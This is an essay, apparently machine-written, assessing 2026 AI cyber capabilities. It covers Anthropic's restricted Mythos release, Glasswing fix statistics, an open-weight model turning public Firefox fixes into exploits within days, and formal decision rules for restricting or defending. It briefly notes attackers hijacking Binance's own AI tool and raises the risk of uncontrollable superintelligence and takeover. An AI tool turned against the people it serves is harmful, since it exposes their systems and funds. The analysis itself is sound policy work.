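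Anthropic imposed two restrictions in April, and they probably bought different amounts of time. Keeping the weights private mattered more. If Anthropic had published them, attackers would have had the model almost at once, so this decision bought nearly all of the five months. The benefit of also limiting hosted access to vetted partners is much less clear. GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month, according to AISI, and by July CAISI was listing it among publicly released models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. Limiting access probably did more to keep criminals from using the strongest exploit-building capabilities than to keep them from finding flaws.

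### Flaws found, reported and fixed

By Anthropic's count, the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A discovered flaw remains dangerous until someone has confirmed and repaired it and users have installed the repair.

Outsiders can follow only part of this work. Anthropic reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a security firm that has tracked the programme since it began, compares the ledger's figures at two dates:

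| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates and 15 fixes, which VulnCheck calls a staggering failure. The ledger also listed over 1,650 duplicates by November, up from two in September. VulnCheck had warned that duplicates would increase, because the longer a finding goes unreported, the more likely it is that someone else will report it first. The public benefits from that earlier report if it came from a defender.

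The ratio of 217 fixes to 37,966 candidates makes the programme look worse than it was, since nobody has checked most of the candidates. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had told maintainers about another 4,866 flaws that they hadn't yet fixed. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that supports only some of VulnCheck's criticisms, points out that the ledger also omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own software.

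The ledger seems to be behind on fixes as well. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws, about 12 per cent, in 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some of the rise since the start of the month may come from better record-keeping.

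Even 12 per cent is low, nearly eight months after the programme began. Checking was the first bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its staff could review only about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidates in six months. At that pace, checking the other 23,000 would take nearly two more years, not counting the time needed for repairs.

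Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. VulnCheck objects that this leaves maintainers to check the findings. It cites curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose developers had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports they received. They confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and rejected the other 19. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's claim that 94 per cent of its reviewed findings are real. Curl's developers and Anthropic may be using different standards, because a genuine bug isn't always a security problem, but under either standard a volunteer has to read every report.

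Organisations that control their own code did much better. Mozilla made its 271 repairs to Firefox, and Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These figures cover different kinds of problem, and the companies chose to publish them, but the contrast with volunteer projects is still large enough to take seriously. *R* was short for a well-funded software maker with early access. For much of the open-source software that everyone else depends on, *R* was well over seven months, so the buffer ran out in August with most of the known flaws still unfixed.

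Another five months of restriction would therefore have helped volunteer projects only if someone had also paid people to check and repair their code. Todd reports that security experts welcomed wider access to Anthropic's models in October but thought fixing flaws was still the bottleneck.

### The gap between publishing a fix and delivering it

Fixing a software flaw can briefly make users less safe. Open-source developers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. The period between publication and delivery is called the patch gap. Exploiting it used to require a lot of skill and time.

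In October Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model had changed that. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available at the time. Each version took at most 48 hours and about 1,000 dollars of computing. The researchers spent over 100,000 dollars in total on the Firefox work, including preparation, so the lower price applies only to someone who has already done that groundwork. Similar spending on Google Chrome produced no successful attack.

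Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update, users may wait seven days for the next. An attacker who needs two days then has five days to use the flaw. The arithmetic is the same as for the adaptation buffer, with *R* equal to seven days and *B* equal to two. Cutting the wait to two days would remove the exposure, at least until attackers got faster.

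Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and deliver them sooner. Keeping fixes private is a small restriction that makes a defensive measure work better, but it will be harder for open-source projects, whose developers usually work in public. Mozilla benefited from the experiment because the researchers reported another flaw that GLM-5.3 had used, which Firefox 159 fixed on 27 October. The researchers explicitly make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

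### The autumn of 2026

A week before that Firefox release, a much larger repair went less smoothly. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws got out early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

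By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left unprotected, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Defenders had found the flaws first and repaired them in time, though this meant some frantic days and some unavailable websites. They got their results from companies' hosted models, which supports the argument for giving defenders wide access to such models.

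On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

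The timing fits the publication of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, but we can't tell from timing alone how much the model contributed. Attackers had other open models, and resold access to hosted models is a failure of a different control. The centre's comment about good practice is more useful because it suggests that many victims could have been safe without new defensive technology, and that the slow part of *R* is getting organisations to use existing defences.

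The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited only about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, which is much the same share as before but of a much larger total.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady while the total rises, attackers exploit more flaws. At 1.4 per cent, they would exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 when the total is below 50,000. These figures don't measure how much damage each exploit does, and they include only the attacks that somebody noticed. They may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in October and November. The steady share is still evidence against the fear that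 AI would let criminals use nearly every flaw that anyone found.

VulnCheck makes a similar argument about the flaws Anthropic found. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 it traced, or 0.45 per cent, compared with about six expected at the general rate. VulnCheck infers that the danger was exaggerated. But the rate would also be low if the programme had succeeded, since flaws are found early so that they can be repaired before attackers use them. With only two cases, the low rate might also be due to chance.

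The largest theft of the season is even harder to interpret. In late October, hackers took about 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The attackers had spent months preparing, partly through sham job interviews, and had hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Restricting the attackers' access to models would have done little to stop those steps, but tighter controls on Binance's tool might have helped.

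### Lambert's reassessment

A few weeks before the worst of this news, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He expected more incidents, with risk accelerating rather than changing suddenly. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed.

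Lambert (2026) returned to this argument on 30 October, after the PHP emergency, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stood by it but was nervous, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive and laborious change in how the industry works with software. He also thinks he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

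Lambert was answering strong statements such as one he quotes from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. On the evidence so far, a model of roughly that level did reach them in August, and the result has been serious but not disastrous. Lambert's plausible explanation is that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for instance, a criminal would also have to get people to visit a malicious website.

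His inference from August to April is much weaker. By the time Zhipu published its weights, defenders had used Mythos Preview for nearly five months. They had found over 10,000 flaws, Firefox had fixed its 271, and AISI and others had given companies warnings to act on. Attackers with an open-weight Mythos in April would have faced software with none of those repairs. August may have gone tolerably because the danger was never very great, or because the delay worked.

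### Why there is no control case

In the sequence from April to November, Anthropic restricted a capability, an open version appeared about five months later, and people can count what happened before and after. This resembles a natural experiment, in which events happen to separate cases much as a researcher would, but a proper comparison would also need the same period without Glasswing, which nobody can observe.

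Comparing software that had early access with software that didn't wouldn't settle it either. Anthropic chose partners who looked after important software, and most had money and expert staff. Their software would probably have had fewer unrepaired flaws in November even if Mythos Preview had never existed. A fairer test would have been to take a group of similar open-source projects, offer access to some of them at random, and compare later break-ins. Somebody could still do this with OSS Scanner if more projects sign up than Anthropic can scan at once.

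Too much else changed at the same time. Companies released other strong models, organisations began using AI agents of their own, and the June export directive cut defenders off from Anthropic's newest models for two weeks. Heavy press coverage may also lead victims to report more attacks.

Anyone who thinks rules can keep a particular hacking ability in a few hands for years has to account for GLM-5.3. Chinese developers, who are outside American jurisdiction, published its weights within five months despite American chip controls, and nobody can recall them. A claim that this kind of capability can be governed for more than about a year now needs a convincing explanation of how to stop Chinese developers from publishing.

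Restriction still helped some defenders. Five months was enough for Mozilla and probably for other large software makers, but not for volunteer maintainers or for organisations that neglect basic precautions. Those organisations might not have used another year any better.

People who expected defence to cope can point to the PHP repair and the steady share of flaws that are exploited, but they have to explain why maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The evidence so far supports the fairly modest claim that defence in software can prevent disaster, but takes more and more resources and leaves many weaker organisations exposed for months.

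### Why the results don't carry over to biology

We can't learn much about engineered diseases from this evidence. AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from its cyber results. Part of the difficulty is that a tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but nobody can safely or lawfully run the equivalent test with a pathogen. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology, and the model answered more of them than American models did. But CAISI scored how readily the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The lag in biology might therefore be longer or shorter than the four months in cyber.

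The record of biological attacks is also much thinner than that of software attacks. Criminals exploit hundreds of software flaws a year, so VulnCheck can calculate a rate and notice if it changes. Biological attacks are so rare that several quiet years would be weak evidence of safety. Most organisations survived a year in which attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of recorded software flaws, but if a similar share of attempts to start an epidemic succeeded, the result might be intolerable.

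A downloaded model can attack a server by itself but can't make a pathogen, so defenders in biology may have more time than the lag between models.

Defenders may need all of that extra time, because their work is mostly physical. When Toner wrote her essay, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, since OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. Suppose, with invented figures, that the buffer for such a capability lasts 24 months and that vaccines, stockpiles and monitoring take 48, leaving 24 months of exposure. A three-month delay, which halved the exposure in the earlier example, would cut this one by only an eighth. To halve it, governments would have to delay the spread by a year, finish the work a year sooner, or do some of each.

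## Decision rules for an uncertain verdict

Governments have to divide their effort between delaying a capability and preparing for it before they know whether the delay will hold. Several decision rules apply to this kind of uncertainty, and they can lead to different choices. Suppose a dangerous capability is either governable, meaning restrictions can keep it from hostile actors for as long as necessary, or ungovernable, meaning those actors will soon have it whatever governments do. A government can restrict the capability, defend against it, or mix the two. The table gives invented losses for each choice, in billions of dollars, including the harm and the cost of the policy.

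| Strategy | Loss if governable | Loss if ungovernable |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 10 | 80 |
| Defend | 40 | 50 |
| Mix | 20 | 55 |

Restriction does very well if it works, but very badly if it fails, because the government will have neglected its defences. A mix of restriction and defence isn't the best choice in either case, but it is fairly close to the best in both.

The usual rule is to choose the lowest expected loss, which weights each loss by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the capability is governable, the expected losses are:

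restrict: 10*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 70*p*

defend: 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 10*p*

mix: 20*p* + 55(1 − *p*) = 55 − 35*p*

Restriction has a lower expected loss than defence when *p* is above 0.5. The mix has the lowest expected loss of the three when *p* is between 0.2 and about 0.71. Defence is best below that range, and restriction is best above it. At *p* = 0.5, the mix's expected loss is 37.5, compared with 45 for each of the other two.

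Two officials who put *p* at 0.3 and 0.65 disagree a lot about whether AI can be governed, but on these figures they should choose the same policy. An official should choose pure restriction only if they are at least 71 per cent sure it will work.

### Choosing without a probability

A government that doesn't trust any value of *p* could choose the strategy with the smallest worst loss. The worst losses are 80 for restriction, 50 for defence and 55 for the mix, so it would defend. This rule is extremely cautious because every strategy in the table does worse in the ungovernable world, so the governable one never affects the choice. The government would choose defence even if it were 99 per cent sure that restriction would work, when the expected loss would be about 40 for defence and 11 for restriction.

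Another rule uses regret, which is the difference between a strategy's loss and the smallest loss that was possible in the same world.

| Strategy | Regret if governable | Regret if ungovernable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Defend | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Mix | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Someone following the minimax regret rule, which is to keep the largest regret as small as possible, would choose the mix. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) report in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* that L. J. Savage described a rule of this kind as practical for people who are vague about probabilities.

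An odd weakness of minimax regret is that the ranking can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose an official adds a total halt to AI development, with a loss of 0 if AI is governable and 95 if it isn't. The halt has a largest regret of 45, so nobody following the rule would pick it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the governable world to 0, which raises defence's largest regret from 30 to 40 and leaves restriction's at 30. Restriction now ranks above defence, although the two tied before and their losses haven't changed. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result.

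### What it is worth to find out

If the government could learn the truth before choosing, it would restrict in the governable world and lose 10 billion dollars, or defend in the ungovernable world and lose 50 billion. At *p* = 0.5, its average loss would be 30 billion. Without the information, its best choice loses an average of 37.5 billion, so learning the truth is worth 7.5 billion. If waiting for the answer would let attackers do 10 billion dollars of damage, the government should act without waiting.

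Finding out whether AI can be governed is worth less when the government has a good compromise between restricting and defending. Without this mix, the government would lose 45 whichever strategy it chose, and finding out would be worth 15.

Real evidence is rarely conclusive, which reduces its value more than one might expect. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time in either world. A favourable result would raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, and the government would restrict, with an expected loss of 24. An unfavourable result would lower *p* to 0.2, where the mix and defence both have an expected loss of 48. The average expected loss is 36, so the study is worth only 1.5. If the study were right 70 per cent of the time, *p* would move to 0.7 or 0.3. The mix would be best in both cases, so the study would be worth nothing because neither result could change the decision.

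Governments should therefore pay for evidence that could change what they do. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking what evidence would count for or against an AI proposal, whether that evidence is likely to arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone could speed it up.

### When a compromise is worse than either strategy

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that compromise between rival views of AI is "unlikely to work". They argue that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, but would make the risks worse by concentrating the market if AI is a normal technology. Encouraging open models would reduce the risks of a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. A government that combined the two policies might get the disadvantages of both.

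The table's figures for the mix are based on the assumption that restriction and defence don't interfere with each other. But the restrictions could keep the best models from hospitals and volunteer programmers, while the government's support for open models could give attackers what the restrictions were supposed to deny them. In that case, the mix might lose 45 in the governable world and 75 in the ungovernable one.

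At *p* = 0.5 its expected loss is now 60, compared with 45 for each of the others, and its largest regret is 35, compared with 30. It also does worse than defence in both worlds, so a government should not choose it at any value of *p*.

Whether a mix is good depends on which measures it contains. Screening synthetic DNA orders doesn't interfere with stockpiling masks, but a ban on open-weight models could hinder a security team that relies on them. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for this difference. They think greater transparency helps on either view of AI and needs no compromise, and they call compromise healthy in research funding. Their warning is best read as applying to the combination of nonproliferation with support for open models. It is much less convincing against mixes in general.

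### The dispute over AI risk probabilities

Kapoor and Narayanan would also object to basing policy on numbers like these. Their earlier essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers how a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents, but no past event is much like human extinction caused by AI. An astronomer can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid from physics and thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Specialist forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent.

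A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much either. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That person might overestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

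They also argue that a state can't legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they regard an unexplained probability as such a belief. Even a reliable estimate of the risk wouldn't be enough, because the effects of each policy are also uncertain, including whether it would do good or harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose two principles instead. Under value pluralism, governments would prefer policies that people with very different values can accept. Under robustness, governments would prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to reduce the uncertainty, for example by funding research on how attackers actually use AI.

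Most of the measures they recommend pass the robustness test, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. But they would also cautiously promote open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. If their view of AI is wrong, that policy could do great harm. They say governments should be ready to change course, but a government can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

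A reader commenting on the earlier essay raised a related problem. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would make it worse. The reader thought policies should also help if the risk is high. Value pluralism has a similar gap, because a developer's neighbours can reject the belief that publishing the model is safe as reasonably as the developer can reject the belief that justifies a licence.

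*A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends explicit probabilities because they communicate more than vague words, show when somebody's view has changed, and let others check who has been right. A simpler argument is that a government that leaves *p* out still makes an assumption about it. With the losses in the first table, pure defence makes sense on expected loss only if *p* is below 0.2, and an official who has to write that assumption down can at least be asked to justify it.

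Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is weaker for *p* than for the probability of extinction. They accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones. One such milestone is an open-weight model matching a particular closed one, and forecasters soon learn whether they got the timing right. An estimate of whether governments can contain a hacking ability for two years can draw on several such cases. The losses in the table are harder to defend, especially the 80, which nobody could calculate from past events if it had to cover a possible AI takeover. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* takes a similar middle position, favouring quantifying uncertainty in general but saying that the probability that a bridge will collapse differs structurally from somebody's 15 per cent estimate of AI doom.

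A single number also leaves out how much the forecaster doesn't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star and that as many as four could. If you guessed from the sides you've seen that the chance of a star is one in three, that number would leave out this range. Lohn calls the lower figure, one in six, Belief and the upper figure, four in six, Plausibility. He would have experts report how certain they are that something will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know.

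Suppose an expert is 30 per cent certain that a capability is governable and 30 per cent certain that it isn't, with the remaining 40 per cent representing ignorance. If we treat Belief and Plausibility as limits on *p*, then *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the original mix is best across that range. An expert who was only 10 per cent certain each way would leave *p* anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the table would no longer give a single best mix. Both experts might have said "50 per cent" if asked for one number. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always work as limits on a probability, particularly after an analyst has combined conflicting expert views.

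### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a method that doesn't require people to agree on a probability. They designed it for what they call deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on how the main forces interact, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the results. They look for a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values.

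People first list the available policies, the uncertainties outside their control, the ways they would measure success, and the possible relationships between these. A computer uses the lists to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one possible future with one strategy. Somebody proposes a strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which it fails. People then change the strategy or accept the failure, and search again.

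Lempert and colleagues tried this on sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They found no fixed strategy that was robust, so they turned to strategies that adapt to new information. Analysts can reintroduce probabilities near the end, when they ask how different those probabilities would have to be to change the choice.

We can run a very small version of the search on the original loss table. Suppose we don't know how much restriction and defence obstruct each other, so we add an unknown loss, called friction, to the mixed strategy in both worlds. The table shows how much friction the mixed strategy can have before another strategy has a lower expected loss.

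| Probability that AI is governable | Friction the mix can bear | Strategy that then overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 | Defend |
| 0.4 | 5 | Defend |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | Either |
| 0.6 | 4 | Restrict |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Restrict |

If friction is above 7.5, the mix doesn't have the lowest expected loss at any probability. An optimist who puts the probability of control at 0.6 and a pessimist who puts it at 0.4 should both choose the mix if friction is below 4, and neither should if it is above 5. They would do better to find out how much their preferred measures interfere with each other than to argue about the probability. Someone who uses minimax regret instead of expected loss would accept much more friction, up to 20.

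*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this way of thinking to the safety policies that AI companies publish. On this account, policymakers who insist on predicting before they act end up either gridlocked, because they can't agree on the assumptions, or overconfident, because they plan for only one future. People who disagree about the probability of a disaster can still tell one another what they would do if the warning signs appeared.

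Robust decision making reduces how much people need to agree about, but they still have to agree on some judgements. Lempert and colleagues say the method is most vulnerable when the scenarios aren't diverse enough, and diverse scenarios are hard to produce for AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for frontier AI nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone say how likely they are. It recommends inventing possible catastrophes systematically and then estimating their losses and probabilities. But if analysts include every disaster anyone can imagine, no strategy will do well in all of them. They have to leave some out as too implausible, which is itself a rough judgement of probability.

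### The value of keeping options open

The calculations so far treat the choice as final, but governments can often act provisionally and decide again later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a choice in which only one option can be reversed. People who preserve a wilderness can still develop it if they learn that it wasn't worth much, but people who develop it can't get it back if they learn how much they valued it. Preserving the wilderness therefore has an extra value, because it lets people use what they learn. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action.

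Publishing a model's weights has the same structure. Suppose a new model has a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, publishing it brings society 20 units of benefit if done now, or 15 if done after a year's delay. If it is dangerous, publishing it does 40 units of harm, regardless of when it is published.

| Choice | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5 |
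| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 40 = 1.25 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 |

Publishing now does more good than harm on average, but it is still a mistake if a year of testing would reveal the danger. The difference in value between waiting with learning and waiting without it, called the quasi-option value, is 10.

That result depends on what people learn while they wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. If people could discover a model's dangers only by watching what others did with its published weights, they would learn nothing by waiting, and publishing at once would be better. Hosted access avoids part of the problem because a company can watch how customers use a model before deciding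 whether to publish the weights.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty, the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge concluded that people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since they are bound to make some mistakes.

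### Publishing weights and entrenching a regulator

Supporters of restriction often argue against publishing weights because it is irreversible. The same argument applies to creating a powerful permanent regulator. Suppose a government is considering an agency that would license every large AI model, with a 25 per cent chance that this is a mistake. The capability might turn out to be ungovernable, so that the agency burdens only people who obey the law, or the largest companies might capture the agency and use it against competitors. If the possible gains and losses are the same as for the weights, the calculation is also the same, and the government should wait. The OECD makes the general point that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as its benefits.

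Collingridge's dilemma applies to the agency too. Before it exists, nobody knows how well its rules will work. After ten years, it is hard to abolish because its staff depend on it, companies that have paid to comply don't want cheaper rivals, and politicians fear being blamed if a disaster soon follows.

Irreversibility is usually a stronger objection to publishing weights than to creating a regulator, because nobody can recall published weights. But a legislature can abolish an agency, and the United States loosened its encryption controls within a decade. The exception would be a regulator that controlled who could use the most capable AI, because it might use that power to prevent its own abolition.

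The objection to publishing is also much stronger for some models than for others. Publishing the first open-weight model with a dangerous new ability takes away everyone's option to restrict that ability, so publishing a fifth changes little. After Zhipu published GLM-5.3, holding back another model with similar hacking skills would have done little to preserve that option for hacking, but holding back one that could design a pathogen might have done a great deal to preserve it for pathogen design.

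Doing nothing doesn't always keep options open. If a government delays regulation to learn more, and a developer publishes dangerous weights in the meantime, the government loses the option it was trying to keep. To remain able to choose between restricting and defending, it needs a way to delay a release for a limited time, under a power that expires. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that governments, by default, revise their rules for new technologies as they learn, because information is so scarce at the start.

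### Formal models of learning and regulation

Economists have recently tried to work out how fast a society should adopt a technology while it learns about the dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. There may be a disaster, in which the technology turns out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. A planner should let a sector adopt the technology when:

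gain from using it now > rate at which a disaster is expected × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if that happens

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the planner gradually lets more sectors adopt the technology. In one example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors couldn't stop using the technology once they had adopted it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce the 20 per cent chance to about 8 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

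Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, but only when its potential damage is large. Its harmful uses become more powerful as it improves, and a short delay gives up little when the eventual benefits are so large. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxing each sector at a different rate could correct this, but a government may not know enough to set the rates. The government could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and allow it elsewhere.

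The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. In the model, people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology, so small trials have no special value. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that if something else can prevent misuse, faster adoption may become the best policy. Better defences would therefore justify looser restrictions, which is a good reason to plan the two together.

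In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from using a technology and from waiting. Their regulator faces a company that may know more about the technology than the regulator does and may care too little about harm to others. They prove that the regulator can get the best possible worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how much the technology can scale up in each period, and the regulator revises it as it learns. A company that stays below the cap usually does so because it expects to learn something worrying, and in their model its caution benefits everyone else too.

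Another advantage of an adaptive speed limit is that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it. Many policies look sensible in advance but become unattractive to enforce later, and companies that expect this will ignore them. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the policies with the best worst-case result, only the adaptive speed limit avoids this problem.

They also say that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature, because stronger systems hadn't caused significant harm and scaling up had taught people a lot. That is fair evidence of how much people learned, but weaker evidence that the letter was wrong at the time, since a precaution can be sensible even if the disaster never comes.

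Waiting for better information can also be the wrong choice for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development early to study safety with pausing later, when stronger models could help with the research. A later pause gives no protection against dangers that arise before it. It is the better choice only if stronger models make the research more productive and anything people learned earlier would have lost its value by then. In one calculation, the best time to start didn't change even when the research became three times as productive over the period.

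The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can hold back every sector, and the company in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can't exceed the speed limit. Both models therefore assume that the technology can be governed, and they show how to use that control well. An equivalent AI system from a developer abroad would cut short the time for learning.

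## Policies that keep both strategies open

Governments can adopt some policies that would be useful whether or not AI proves governable, and they can prepare restrictions without imposing them yet. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan sort resilience policies into four groups. They call the first three "no regret" because they expect these policies to help whatever AI becomes. The fourth would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The table adds a rough judgement of what each group would cost.

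| Group | Examples | Cost if AI proves governable | Cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting democratic institutions | A free press, fair labour markets | Public money, though the benefits don't depend on AI | The same |
| Building the capacity to act | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Money and paperwork, but regulators would need the same experts | Money and paperwork |
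| Preparing directly | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Some defences turn out to be unnecessary | Very little |
| Spreading control | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Possibly very high | Low, because hostile actors would soon have the capability anyway |

Calling these policies "no regret" is a slight exaggeration, since money a government spends on early warning can't also pay for inspectors. But most of the costs are modest, and the second group helps restriction as much as defence, because an agency needs to know what a model can do both to license it sensibly and to warn hospitals about it.

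The third and fourth groups are hard to separate fully. The third includes encouraging defenders to use AI, which can depend on a policy in the fourth, making AI widely available for defence. A volunteer programmer, for example, can't use a strong model until somebody provides one. Monitored, hosted access would meet much of this need, and the company hosting the model could withdraw that access later.

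Governments could also treat the policies in the fourth group separately, because a legislature can merge two regulators that get in each other's way, but nobody can recall published weights. Some people who want stricter rules also want several regulators. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies would have to follow more sets of rules, but one weak regulator couldn't undo the work of the others.

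### What opposed forecasters agree on

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kapoor and Narayanan published "AI as Normal Technology" the same month. In July Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

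The two groups then wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which appeared that November. They agreed on several policies:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and outside researchers need stronger legal protection.
- Governments need experts who can follow what AI companies are doing.
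- Current AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
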